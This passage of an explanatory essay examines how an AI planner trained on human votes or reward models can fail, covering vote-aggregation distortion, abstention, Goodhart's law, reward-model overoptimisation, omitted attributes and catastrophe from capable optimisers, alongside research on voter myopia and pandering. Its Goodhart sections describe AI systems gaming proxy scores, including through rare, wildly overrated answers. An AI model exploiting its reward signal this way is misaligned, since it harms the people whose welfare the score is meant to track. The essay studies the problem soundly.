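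If the probability of a vote rose linearly with the difference in utility, enough votes would show which answer had the highest average utility. The actual curve flattens out, because someone who already votes for an answer nearly every time cannot express a stronger preference. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the remaining users value a at 0 and the others at 0.1. If everyone always voted for the answer they valued more, a would lose to each of the others by four to one. With noisy votes, a wins about half the time against each of them, so the strength of the minority's preference has some effect. But a gives users about 2.5 times as much utility on average, and we cannot tell from the votes that it is better than the other answers.

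Gölz and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.1 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. Unlike the classic results, the limit does not keep growing with the number of options. One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves it. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in direct comparisons.

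Alipour and Goyal (2026) show in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda count does at most twice as badly as this limit, a tighter bound than the earlier one by Gölz and colleagues. They find the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats and ignores the margins. Plurality can do much worse, because it ignores everything below a voter's first choice. So using more of the ranking helps when votes are noisy, in contrast to the classic results.

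Developers usually keep a trained chatbot close to the original model, which adds a complication. Suppose that people mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the original model almost never gives. Most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, but a few love b. Those few choose b over c so reliably that b can win more of its comparisons than a, and so get a higher score. The chatbot can't switch to c without moving too far from the original model, so it gives b, although most people prefer a. Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases the distortion of the standard training method can grow exponentially with β.

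These figures are worst cases, and losses in practice may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested several methods on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They gave each method one simulated comparison per person, then used other people's ratings to measure welfare in six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise. Nash learning produced one mixture of coffees for everybody. Its distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, which means the best permitted mixture for that group would have given its members about 28 percent more welfare.

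Serving the four coffees equally often gave a worst-group figure of 1.12. Nash learning therefore did worse than no training for the group it served worst, although it raised average welfare. A method that could serve different mixtures to different groups lowered the figure to 1.08. These losses are modest, but the experiment required every method to stay fairly close to an equal mixture, which limited how badly any of them could do. Coffee is also easy to personalise, whereas a planner dividing one shared fund has to choose a single scheme for everybody.

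### Majorities and minorities

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method may inherit the "tyranny of the majority" from democracy. They consider this less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as they would in most real income distributions. They suggest adding terms to the planner's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do.

Their point about numbers is reasonable, but the head player also has some protection that many minorities lack. The tail players want the head player's coins in the fund, and the head player will stop contributing if a scheme takes too much. Suppose instead that three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has only 2. If everybody contributes everything under the libertarian scheme, the three rich players get 16 coins each and the poor player gets 3.2. A scheme that pays the poor player nothing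 gives each rich player 17.07, and wins by three votes to one. If the poor player then stops contributing and keeps the 2 coins, the rich players still get 16 each, as they did under the libertarian scheme, so they lose nothing by trying. When a majority needs this little from a minority, votes give a planner almost no reason to protect the minority.

There is still a case for counting every vote equally, because a planner that gave more weight to stronger preferences would encourage people to exaggerate and would favour anyone with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point about reward models. They note that the Borda count typically gives too little weight to extreme utilities, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Extra weight is easier to defend for low-income students, because other people can verify their need for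 a grant, than for users who only say they care more.

### People who do not vote

The argument so far has assumed that everyone votes, but abstention can make a vote more informative. In the example that produced a distortion of 3, half of the voters barely cared which option won. If they had stayed at home, the other half would have chosen the better option. Abstention is less reassuring when people stay at home because voting takes effort or because they are relying on others to vote.

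Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, tested the effect of such costs in an experiment with hypotheses registered in advance. They recruited 76 groups of five people to play 25 rounds of a game much like the investment game, but without an AI planner. Each player received 10 units per round and decided how much to put into a fund, which then doubled. Some groups always shared the fund equally, while the others voted on whether to give it to those who had contributed at least the average, to those who had contributed no more than the average, or to everyone equally. Players could also abstain. Voting was free in some of these groups and cost 1 or 3 units in others.

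| Condition | Average contribution | Abstention | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no vote | 3.88 | – | 13.88 |
| Free voting | 6.99 | 2.4% | 16.99 |
| Voting costs 1 unit | 6.44 | 26.7% | 15.72 |
| Voting costs 3 units | 5.12 | 40.0% | 13.35 |

The earnings follow from the study's averages: 10 units minus the contribution, plus the player's share of the fund, minus any voting cost. Free voting made the groups more cooperative and better off. When a vote cost 3 units, people still contributed more than they did without voting, but the money they spent on votes more than cancelled out the gain. (The difference in earnings between these two conditions is small enough that it could be due to chance.)

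Voting costs also gave people a reason to let others vote. Salahshour and colleagues compared voters' and abstainers' shares of the fund, after voting costs, within the same group and round. Abstainers got 3.48 units less than voters when voting was free, but 1.84 units more when it cost 3 units. Where voting was costly, abstention rose more after rounds in which abstainers had got more than voters. Salahshour and colleagues call this democratic free riding, in which people benefit from a rule that rewards contributors but leave others to pay for keeping it in place.

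The remaining voters did not turn against contributors on any large scale, so the result of a vote could look healthy while turnout kept falling. A planner trained only on vote shares could not detect this decline. Koster and colleagues avoided the problem by making the vote free and part of the session. Rating a chatbot's answer takes only a few seconds but rarely benefits the rater, so people have a similar incentive to leave it to others.

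Some people cannot vote at all. In a vote among the company's customers, low-income students who might need the Pell Grant but do not use the chatbot have no say, even if their younger siblings later rely on it. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that researchers who train a system on preferences have to decide which groups to sample. The original study recruited voters through crowdsourcing platforms, which was adequate for a game that affected only its players but would be a poor way to choose voters for a tax policy.

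Even a vote that includes every participant leaves out any outsiders the decision affects. Suppose that each coin players contribute to the investment game earns the group 0.6 coins but costs people outside it 0.7 coins, perhaps because the fund invests in a factory that pollutes their water. If everyone in the [10, 2, 2, 2] group contributes everything, the players gain 9.6 coins and the outsiders lose 11.2. All four players might vote for the scheme that encourages this, and the planner would receive a perfect score for a policy that leaves people poorer overall.

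## What happens as the planner optimises harder

Even if everyone a rule affects can vote on it, and their votes reflect how much each gains or loses, people will still misjudge some rules. A planner that searches through more rules has more chances to find one they overrate. The harm this does depends on the pattern of the mistakes, especially on how large the rarest ones are.

### Choosing the best of a thousand rules

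Let W be the welfare a rule produces and let its approval be A = W + E, where E is the error in people's judgement. Suppose W and E are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with averages of zero and variances σ_W² and σ_E². The planner sees only A. If a rule's approval is a, the probability that its welfare is w is proportional to

exp(−w²/2σ_W²) × exp(−(a − w)²/2σ_E²).

The first factor measures how common rules with welfare w are, and the second how common the error is that would make up the difference. Completing the square in w shows that the product is another bell curve, centred on

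E[W | A = a] = a × σ_W² / (σ_W² + σ_E²).

Expected welfare is therefore a fixed share of approval, and that share is one half when the two variances are equal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula for a reward model with random errors.

If both variances are 1, approval has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning rule's approval averages about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41) and its welfare about 2.3.

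| Rules searched | Winner's approval | Winner's welfare | Welfare if the planner could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The longer the planner searches, the more the winning rule's approval overstates its benefit to welfare. But a longer search still finds better rules, so the regressional variant of Goodhart's law is fairly harmless.

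This can hold even when the errors are correlated with welfare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the calculation to normal errors that have covariance c with welfare. The share becomes (σ_W² + c) / (σ_W² + σ_E² + 2c), which is positive whenever approval and welfare are positively correlated. So if welfare and the errors are both normally distributed, approval that is useful evidence about ordinary rules is also useful evidence about extraordinary ones.

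### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but more common under a heavy-tailed one, where the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Votes might have heavy-tailed errors if people copy each other, so that a few rules get far more support than they deserve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models approval as welfare plus an error. It proves that if the error is independent of welfare and has sufficiently heavier tails, the average welfare of the options above an approval threshold returns to that of a randomly picked option as the threshold rises. If welfare and error have the same normal distribution, an option with an approval of 10 most likely gets 5 from each. If the error is heavy-tailed, the option most likely has ordinary welfare and an enormous error.

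The table below compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones. In both cases, welfare is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The normal errors also have a variance of 1, and the heavy-tailed errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

| Share of rules selected | Average welfare with normal errors | Average welfare with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
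| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

On ordinary rules, heavy-tailed approval has a correlation of 0.76 with welfare, against 0.71 for the other kind, so a designer who checked both would slightly prefer it. It also does slightly better when the planner picks from the top tenth, but selecting harder than that makes people worse off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same rise and fall when welfare has an upper limit and errors follow a power law. They suggest that with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on their assumptions and would be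 far too strict for the example in the table, where welfare has no upper limit and being more selective helps until about the top tenth.

Keeping a trained chatbot close to the original model does not reliably prevent this. Developers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original model, by very occasionally giving wildly overrated answers.

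They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with one of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, roughly like a normal distribution, though one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

### Errors that depend on welfare

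Even light-tailed errors can stop harder optimisation from raising welfare if their size depends on welfare. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, people judge very good and very bad options perfectly but make normally distributed errors about options with welfare between −1 and 1. These errors are large enough that nearly all extremely high scores go to the middling options, so welfare never rises above 1 however selective the planner is.

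Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possibilities by what happens as selection becomes extreme:

| Case | Effect of extreme selection |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal among the top options, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
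| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

Normal errors are benign if welfare varies more than the errors do, and independent heavy-tailed errors are weak. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where the correlation among the top options turns negative.)

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, welfare is never below 0 and averages 1, and worse options tend to have larger errors in their favour. If errors exceed x with probability 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average welfare of about 0.0001. In this example, average welfare falls faster when the errors have thinner tails, so the thickness of the tail alone does not determine what happens to welfare. A planner might face something similar if the most harmful policies were also the easiest to oversell.

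El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that expected welfare can fall without limit as the planner optimises harder. In their worst case, errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of welfare, but extreme errors are more common for worse options. A designer who checked only the average and spread of the errors would find nothing wrong.

### Attributes missing from the score

Errors can depend on welfare in this way when the score omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which welfare depends on several attributes of the world, but designers score the planner on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the planner can increase one attribute only by reducing another. If its search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because if one were any higher, the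 planner could still reduce it to increase a scored attribute.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Welfare is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents people's limited attention. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The figures below follow one possible path, with the squares adding up to 100 at every stage.

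| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system is useful at first because the community started with too little of what the designers measured. Welfare peaks when the four attributes are equal, then falls while the score keeps rising. The final step raises the score by about 0.14 and lowers welfare by nearly 2 points.

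The loss stops there because there is nothing to gain in this example from going below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The main reason to expect the first condition is diminishing returns, meaning that the more there is of an attribute, the less people gain from moving further resources into it.

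Diminishing returns are common, but the second condition depends on what the planner controls. DeepMind's planner in the investment game could only divide a fund into four shares. It could treat a player badly, but it couldn't sacrifice players' health or friendships to win votes. A planner that ran a city's budget could sacrifice many more of the things that residents' welfare depends on.

### How fragile welfare is

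A score can include everything people care about and still get the trade-offs wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such scores, following Neth's criticism that the earlier model considered only scores with something missing. It shows that if the possible states are bounded, a planner with the wrong trade-offs can end up at any point where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. The possible harm therefore depends on how bad the worst of those points is. In one example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. It might put so much weight on meals that it sacrifices satisfaction completely, although it would always prefer more satisfaction if that didn't reduce the number of meals.

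Cross and colleagues also ask whether designers could rule out disasters by testing how often a score agrees with human values. In another example, an AI system controls a railway junction whose two switches have four possible settings. Its score is right for three of them but highest for the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a mistake about one of them could still make the system choose a crash. If the possible states form a continuous range, no such test can rule out disaster, however strict, because a score can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state.

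These results show that disastrous scores exist, but they do not establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a very natural error, and they expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that optimises virtually any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under these conditions, nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, and the system can reach whichever outcome its objective ranks highest. To make the objective safe, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The paper measures this information in bits, and a million comparisons between two answers supply at most a million bits.

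In their account, the danger comes from competence. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random might cause minor problems, but it would probably not write a change that the engineers accepted. They also prove that the right limit on the system's capabilities prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so optimisation is not always harmful. A planner that can only divide a fund is far from meeting their conditions, but an agent that can act across a whole company's systems is closer.

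### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further gains on the proxy lower the true objective. Measuring it requires very many true scores, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in a neural network), whose scores they treated as the "gold" standard. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its judgements. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each of these proxies and scored its answers with the gold model.

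They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence from the original chatbot is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

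where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at the best of about 1,400 answers and be back where it started at the best of about 200 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors would make the gain roughly proportional to d, with no peak. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting this benign kind of error, and they attribute β mostly to moving beyond the answers the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise think the decline comes from errors that depend on quality, since the reward models they tested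 did not appear to have heavy tails.

Larger proxies and more data delayed or reduced the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

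√min(log M, K).

In their theory, training resembles picking the best of many normal draws, as in the thousand-rule example, except that the planner learns about the draws only through comparisons. When K is well below log M, the planner misses possible gains. When K is well above log M, the data cannot support further gains, and the planner risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. The right amount of optimisation therefore depends on how much feedback people have given the planner, and it grows slowly, as log M.

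They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, and about 95 percent when noise reversed a third of the judgements. Over the tested range, a 500-fold increase in M raises the square root of log M by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

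The gold score in both studies is a larger model's prediction of what people would prefer, so neither study measured welfare or even human approval. The curves show how far a proxy for that prediction can diverge from it. If people overrate confident or flattering answers, the gold model probably does too, and its score could rise while the answers become less useful. Gao and colleagues say their experiments do not capture the gap between raters' labels and what people actually intend, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences for later work. Reward models also tend to make similar mistakes, which may make a proxy look more reliable than it is. The experiments support the idea that a learned score can fail when a planner optimises it hard, but a designer cannot use them to predict when welfare will start to fall.

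### When more optimisation is harmless

The simplest guarantee comes from a limit on the largest error. If approval is never more than δ above or below welfare, the most approved option has at most 2δ less welfare than the best option, meaning the one with the highest welfare. The most approved option's welfare is at least its approval minus δ, its approval is at least that of the best option, and the best option's approval is at least its welfare minus δ. This holds however many options the planner searches, but the limit must apply to every option it can reach, so a low average error is not enough.

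Optimisation can also help without such a limit if welfare has heavier tails than the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the errors both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the measure is an excellent guide among the top options. This might hold in medical research, if a few treatments are hundreds of times better than the rest and people's misjudgements are much smaller than those differences. A planner searching for the highest-rated treatments would then find exceptionally good ones more often than badly overrated ones.

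It also helps to correct scores for uncertainty before comparing them. Suppose welfare has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One rule has an approval of 4 with an error variance of 1. Another has an approval of 3 with an error variance of only 0.1, because many more people rated it. The normal formula gives an expected welfare of 2 for the first rule and about 2.7 for the second, so the planner should choose the second despite its lower approval. If every score equals expected welfare given the evidence, raising the average score raises expected welfare by the same amount. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy of this kind in their proofs. However, it is hard to know how large the errors are for options unlike any that people have judged before.

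Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a score that omits some attributes is safe if it values the others correctly and the planner leaves the omitted ones unchanged. In the recommender example, the designers could fix diversity and well-being at 5 each, and the system could then raise revenue and engagement only where that did not reduce those two. Alternatively, designers can revise the score often enough to keep it focused on what people currently care about most. Small steps then improve welfare, provided the planner does not waste resources.

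Without one of these guarantees, designers would need to know when to stop. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will turn harmful. The formula from Aouad and colleagues partly answers this by predicting how the stopping point should move as people supply more comparisons. But to find the stopping point itself, the researchers had to check the chatbot's answers against the gold score, and designers have no such score for welfare.

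## What voters do not see or remember

Governments have no direct measure of welfare either. Elected officials keep their jobs by winning approval, so economists and political scientists have spent decades studying what happens when voters miss part of what a government does.

Part of the problem is how an official divides limited resources. Suppose a mayor has £10 million to split between resurfacing roads, which everybody notices, and repairing water pipes, which hardly anybody does. If the mayor spends x million on roads and h million on pipes, residents' welfare is √x + √h, so each extra million does less good than the last. The best budget is an even split, which gives a welfare of 4.47. But if voters notice only a fraction s of the benefit of the pipes before they vote, the mayor wins most votes by maximising √x + s√h. At the maximum, the last pound wins as many votes on roads as on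 pipes, so 1/√x = s/√h, and therefore

h/x = s².

If voters notice half the benefit of pipes, pipes get a fifth of the money and welfare is 5 percent below its best. If they notice a tenth, pipes get 1 percent and welfare is 23 percent below its best. The mayor doesn't have to deceive anyone for this to happen, and voters are right about everything they have noticed. A benefit that arrives after the vote has the same effect as one that nobody sees.

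### Booms before elections

William Nordhaus published the best-known model of this problem, the political business cycle, in 1975. In his model, a government can reduce unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, but this raises inflation both now and later. Voters judge the government by the economy's recent performance. The model predicts that governments will fight inflation early in their terms and stimulate the economy as elections approach (Nordhaus 1989). It also predicts that, because voters look backwards, governments will plan over a short horizon and the economy will settle at high inflation. This high inflation may be worse for voters than the cycle itself, since it persists after the election.

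Voters with short memories can reward a worse record. Suppose one government raises incomes by 2 percentage points in each of its four years, for a total of 8. Another raises them by 1 point in each of the first three years and by 4 in the last, for a total of 7. If voters give each year half the weight of the year after it, the first government scores 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3.75, and the second scores 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 4.875.

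One objection is that voters would have to fall for the same trick at every election. Rogoff (1990), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, showed that budget cycles can arise even if they do not. In his model, voters cannot directly observe how competent a government is. A competent government can provide more for the same money, so it may cut taxes or spend visibly before an election to prove its ability. Voters understand this and judge its competence correctly. Preventing these tax cuts and spending could make voters worse off, because they would know less about whom to elect.

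The evidence on budgets before elections is mixed. Shi and Svensson, in *Conditional Political Budget Cycles*, studied a large panel of countries and found that spending rises and revenue falls before elections, with large differences between developed and developing countries. They attribute the differences to how much politicians gain from staying in power and how many voters are informed. But Brender and Drazen, in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, found that the cycle disappeared when they removed new democracies from their sample. An earlier draft, *Where Does the Political Fiscal Cycle Really Come From?* (2003), suggested that manipulation may work in new democracies because voters there have less experience of elections or less information.

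That explanation is in doubt because voters in new democracies do not seem to reward election-year deficits either, as Brender and Drazen (2007) note in their research review, *Electoral Fiscal Policy in New, Old, and Fragile Democracies*. Their *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* found that economic growth helps leaders win re-election only in less developed countries and new democracies, where voters responded to growth over the leader's whole term and not to growth in the election year. Alesina and Rosenthal had earlier questioned the claim that American voters are short-sighted, using a model that did at least as well as one in which voters reward a good economy just before the election.

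Reviews that pool many studies disagree about whether there is a general cycle. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, found that a statistically significant cycle remained after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, analysed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much clearer evidence that researchers report their results selectively. A large, universal cycle therefore looks unlikely, and some leaders may be spending money to win votes without gaining any.

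### When the official knows better

Even voters with perfect memories can reward a bad decision if they see what an official did but not whether it was right. Officials pander when they make the popular choice despite having good reason to think it is wrong.

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole model an official who makes one decision before an election. The winner then makes another. Suppose the first decision is whether to rebuild a town's levee or cut taxes. Voters think there is a 60 percent chance that the levee is sound, so they favour the tax cut. The mayor has read the engineers' report and knows whether it is sound. Four out of five candidates for mayor want whatever is best for voters, one in five wants the opposite, and voters cannot tell them apart.

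The mayor values making his or her preferred choice at 1 and staying in office at 1.5. Let q be the probability that voters learn before the election whether the decision was right. If they learn, they re-elect the mayor only if the decision was right. If they do not, suppose they re-elect only a mayor who cut taxes.

Suppose the levee is unsound and the mayor wants what is best for the town. Rebuilding gives the mayor 1 + 1.5q, because it wins re-election only if voters learn the truth. Cutting taxes gives 1.5 × (1 − q), because it wins re-election unless they learn the truth. The mayor does better by cutting taxes whenever q is below 1/6.

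If voters never learn the truth, every mayor cuts taxes, so the first decision is right 60 percent of the time. Voters also learn nothing about the mayor, so the second decision is right 80 percent of the time, the same as with a randomly chosen candidate. The table compares this with other arrangements, using Maskin and Tirole's results for how mayors and voters behave.

| Who decides | Expected number of right decisions out of two |
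|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official who never faces election | 1.60 |
| An elected mayor, if voters never learn the truth in time | 1.40 |
| An elected mayor, with a 40% chance that they learn it in time | 1.69 |
| An elected mayor, with an 80% chance that they learn it in time | 1.80 |

An elected mayor leaves the town worse off than an unelected official would when voters cannot check the result of a decision, but better off when they probably can. If voters have an 80 percent chance of learning the result, even a mayor with bad intentions makes the right first decision, because staying in office is worth more to the mayor than getting his or her way. Pandering works even when voters recognise it. They know that every mayor is cutting taxes to win votes, but they have no reason to expect better from a challenger.

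Elections can also affect what officials try to find out. A mayor who plans to cut taxes whatever the engineers find has no reason to spend time or money on their report, but may gladly pay for an opinion poll. Maskin and Tirole therefore suggest that judges or appointed officials may be better at technical decisions. Their related paper, *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, models officials who spend on particular groups to show that they share those groups' concerns. This widens the deficit if voters cannot see the spending's effect on it. If voters can see the deficit but do not know how inclined the official is to spend, elections may instead encourage restraint.

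Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts developed another theory of pandering in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). Their official tries to look competent, whereas Maskin and Tirole's tries to look well-intentioned. Voters expect a competent official to know which policy is right, and they already think the popular policy is right, so an unpopular choice makes them doubt the official's competence. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof" in an article about the research. If the public is unlikely to learn the outcome, an official may do best to choose the popular policy, even if it is probably wrong.

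Their theory also allows for leadership, since an official can sometimes improve the chance of re-election by choosing an unpopular policy that is good for voters. In other conditions, an official can gain by choosing a policy that is both unpopular and bad for voters. Officials' behaviour depends on the strength of the challenger and on how likely voters are to learn the policy's result, so the theory does not predict that officials always follow the polls.

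### Disaster relief and disaster prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses natural disasters to test whether voters reward the policies that help them most. It combines records of disaster damage and federal spending in US counties with results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. It compares each county with itself in different election years, after removing nationwide changes. This reduces the risk of mistaking a lasting difference between places such as Florida and Ohio for an effect of spending.

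Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief.

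Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Statistical uncertainty in the damage estimate alone means the long-run figure could range from roughly $3 to $27, but even $3 would justify the spending. The estimate is an average over projects that governments chose to fund, so the next project might prevent less damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

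Healy and Malhotra found little sign that voters had forgotten anything, although they call voters myopic. Relief in the year before the election won no more votes than relief spread over three years. Presidents got no credit even for preparedness projects that started and finished within a single term, so confusion about which president was responsible does not explain the result. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, did not win votes either.

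The form of the spending mattered more. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, and not when it was collective, such as grants for clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness that they received personally. Part of the apparent preference for relief over preparedness may be a preference for direct payments over collective spending.

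Recent surveys also suggest that voters want prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes research by Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short, who surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and followed up in 2023. When people had to choose, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent relief. A majority supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or another trade-off. In a separate 2023 study, people divided $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median share for preparedness was 48 percent, far more than its actual share of US spending.

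Legislators may have misread the public. The 2035 Initiative, a climate-policy research group, reports in *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* that legislators typically assume people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Gilens and colleagues point out that the earlier research inferred what voters wanted from how they voted, without asking them.

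The two sets of findings can both be right, because answering a survey is a different task from voting. Researchers tell survey respondents that prevention is an option and ask them to compare it with relief. Someone choosing a president may never have heard of a local flood-control project, and if the project works, no flood occurs to draw their attention to it. In the cold-water experiments, people likewise chose better between described options than between remembered ones.

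Voters decide on prevention directly in referendums, and Gilens and colleagues found support for it there too. Healy and Malhotra mention a 2006 referendum, held the year after Hurricane Katrina, in which 64 percent of Californian voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won 67 percent in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly affect.

Public interest in flood protection can fade, however. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which accounts for some of the drop but probably not all of it.

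The timing and wording of the question could therefore decide which policy an AI planner chooses. The planner might fund the levee if it learns from people's choices between described budgets, but send out cheques if it learns from how satisfied people were last year.

### Voting in experimental games

Researchers studying real elections find it hard to tell whether somebody voted against their interests or wanted something the researchers did not measure. Experiments where people play games for money reduce this problem because the researchers know how much money players earn under each rule.

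Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, tested whether people foresee how a new rule will change behaviour. In an example game with invented payoffs, two players get 10 coins each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 12 and the other gets 2. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by defecting, so both defect and end up with 4.

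A tax of 1 coin on cooperating and 4 on defecting lowers every payoff but makes cooperating the better choice. Against a cooperator, cooperating now pays 9 coins and defecting pays 8. Against a defector, cooperating pays 1 and defecting pays 0. Two self-interested players therefore end up with 9 coins each, instead of the 4 they would get without the tax. A voter who expects the other player to keep defecting sees only that the tax cuts their best available payoff from 4 to 1, and votes against it.

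In an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, a majority voted against rules that imposed a direct cost but would have raised their earnings by getting people to cooperate. People also supported rules that offered direct benefits but lowered earnings by creating a conflict between individual and group interests. They underestimated how much a new rule would change other players' behaviour, and this affected their votes.

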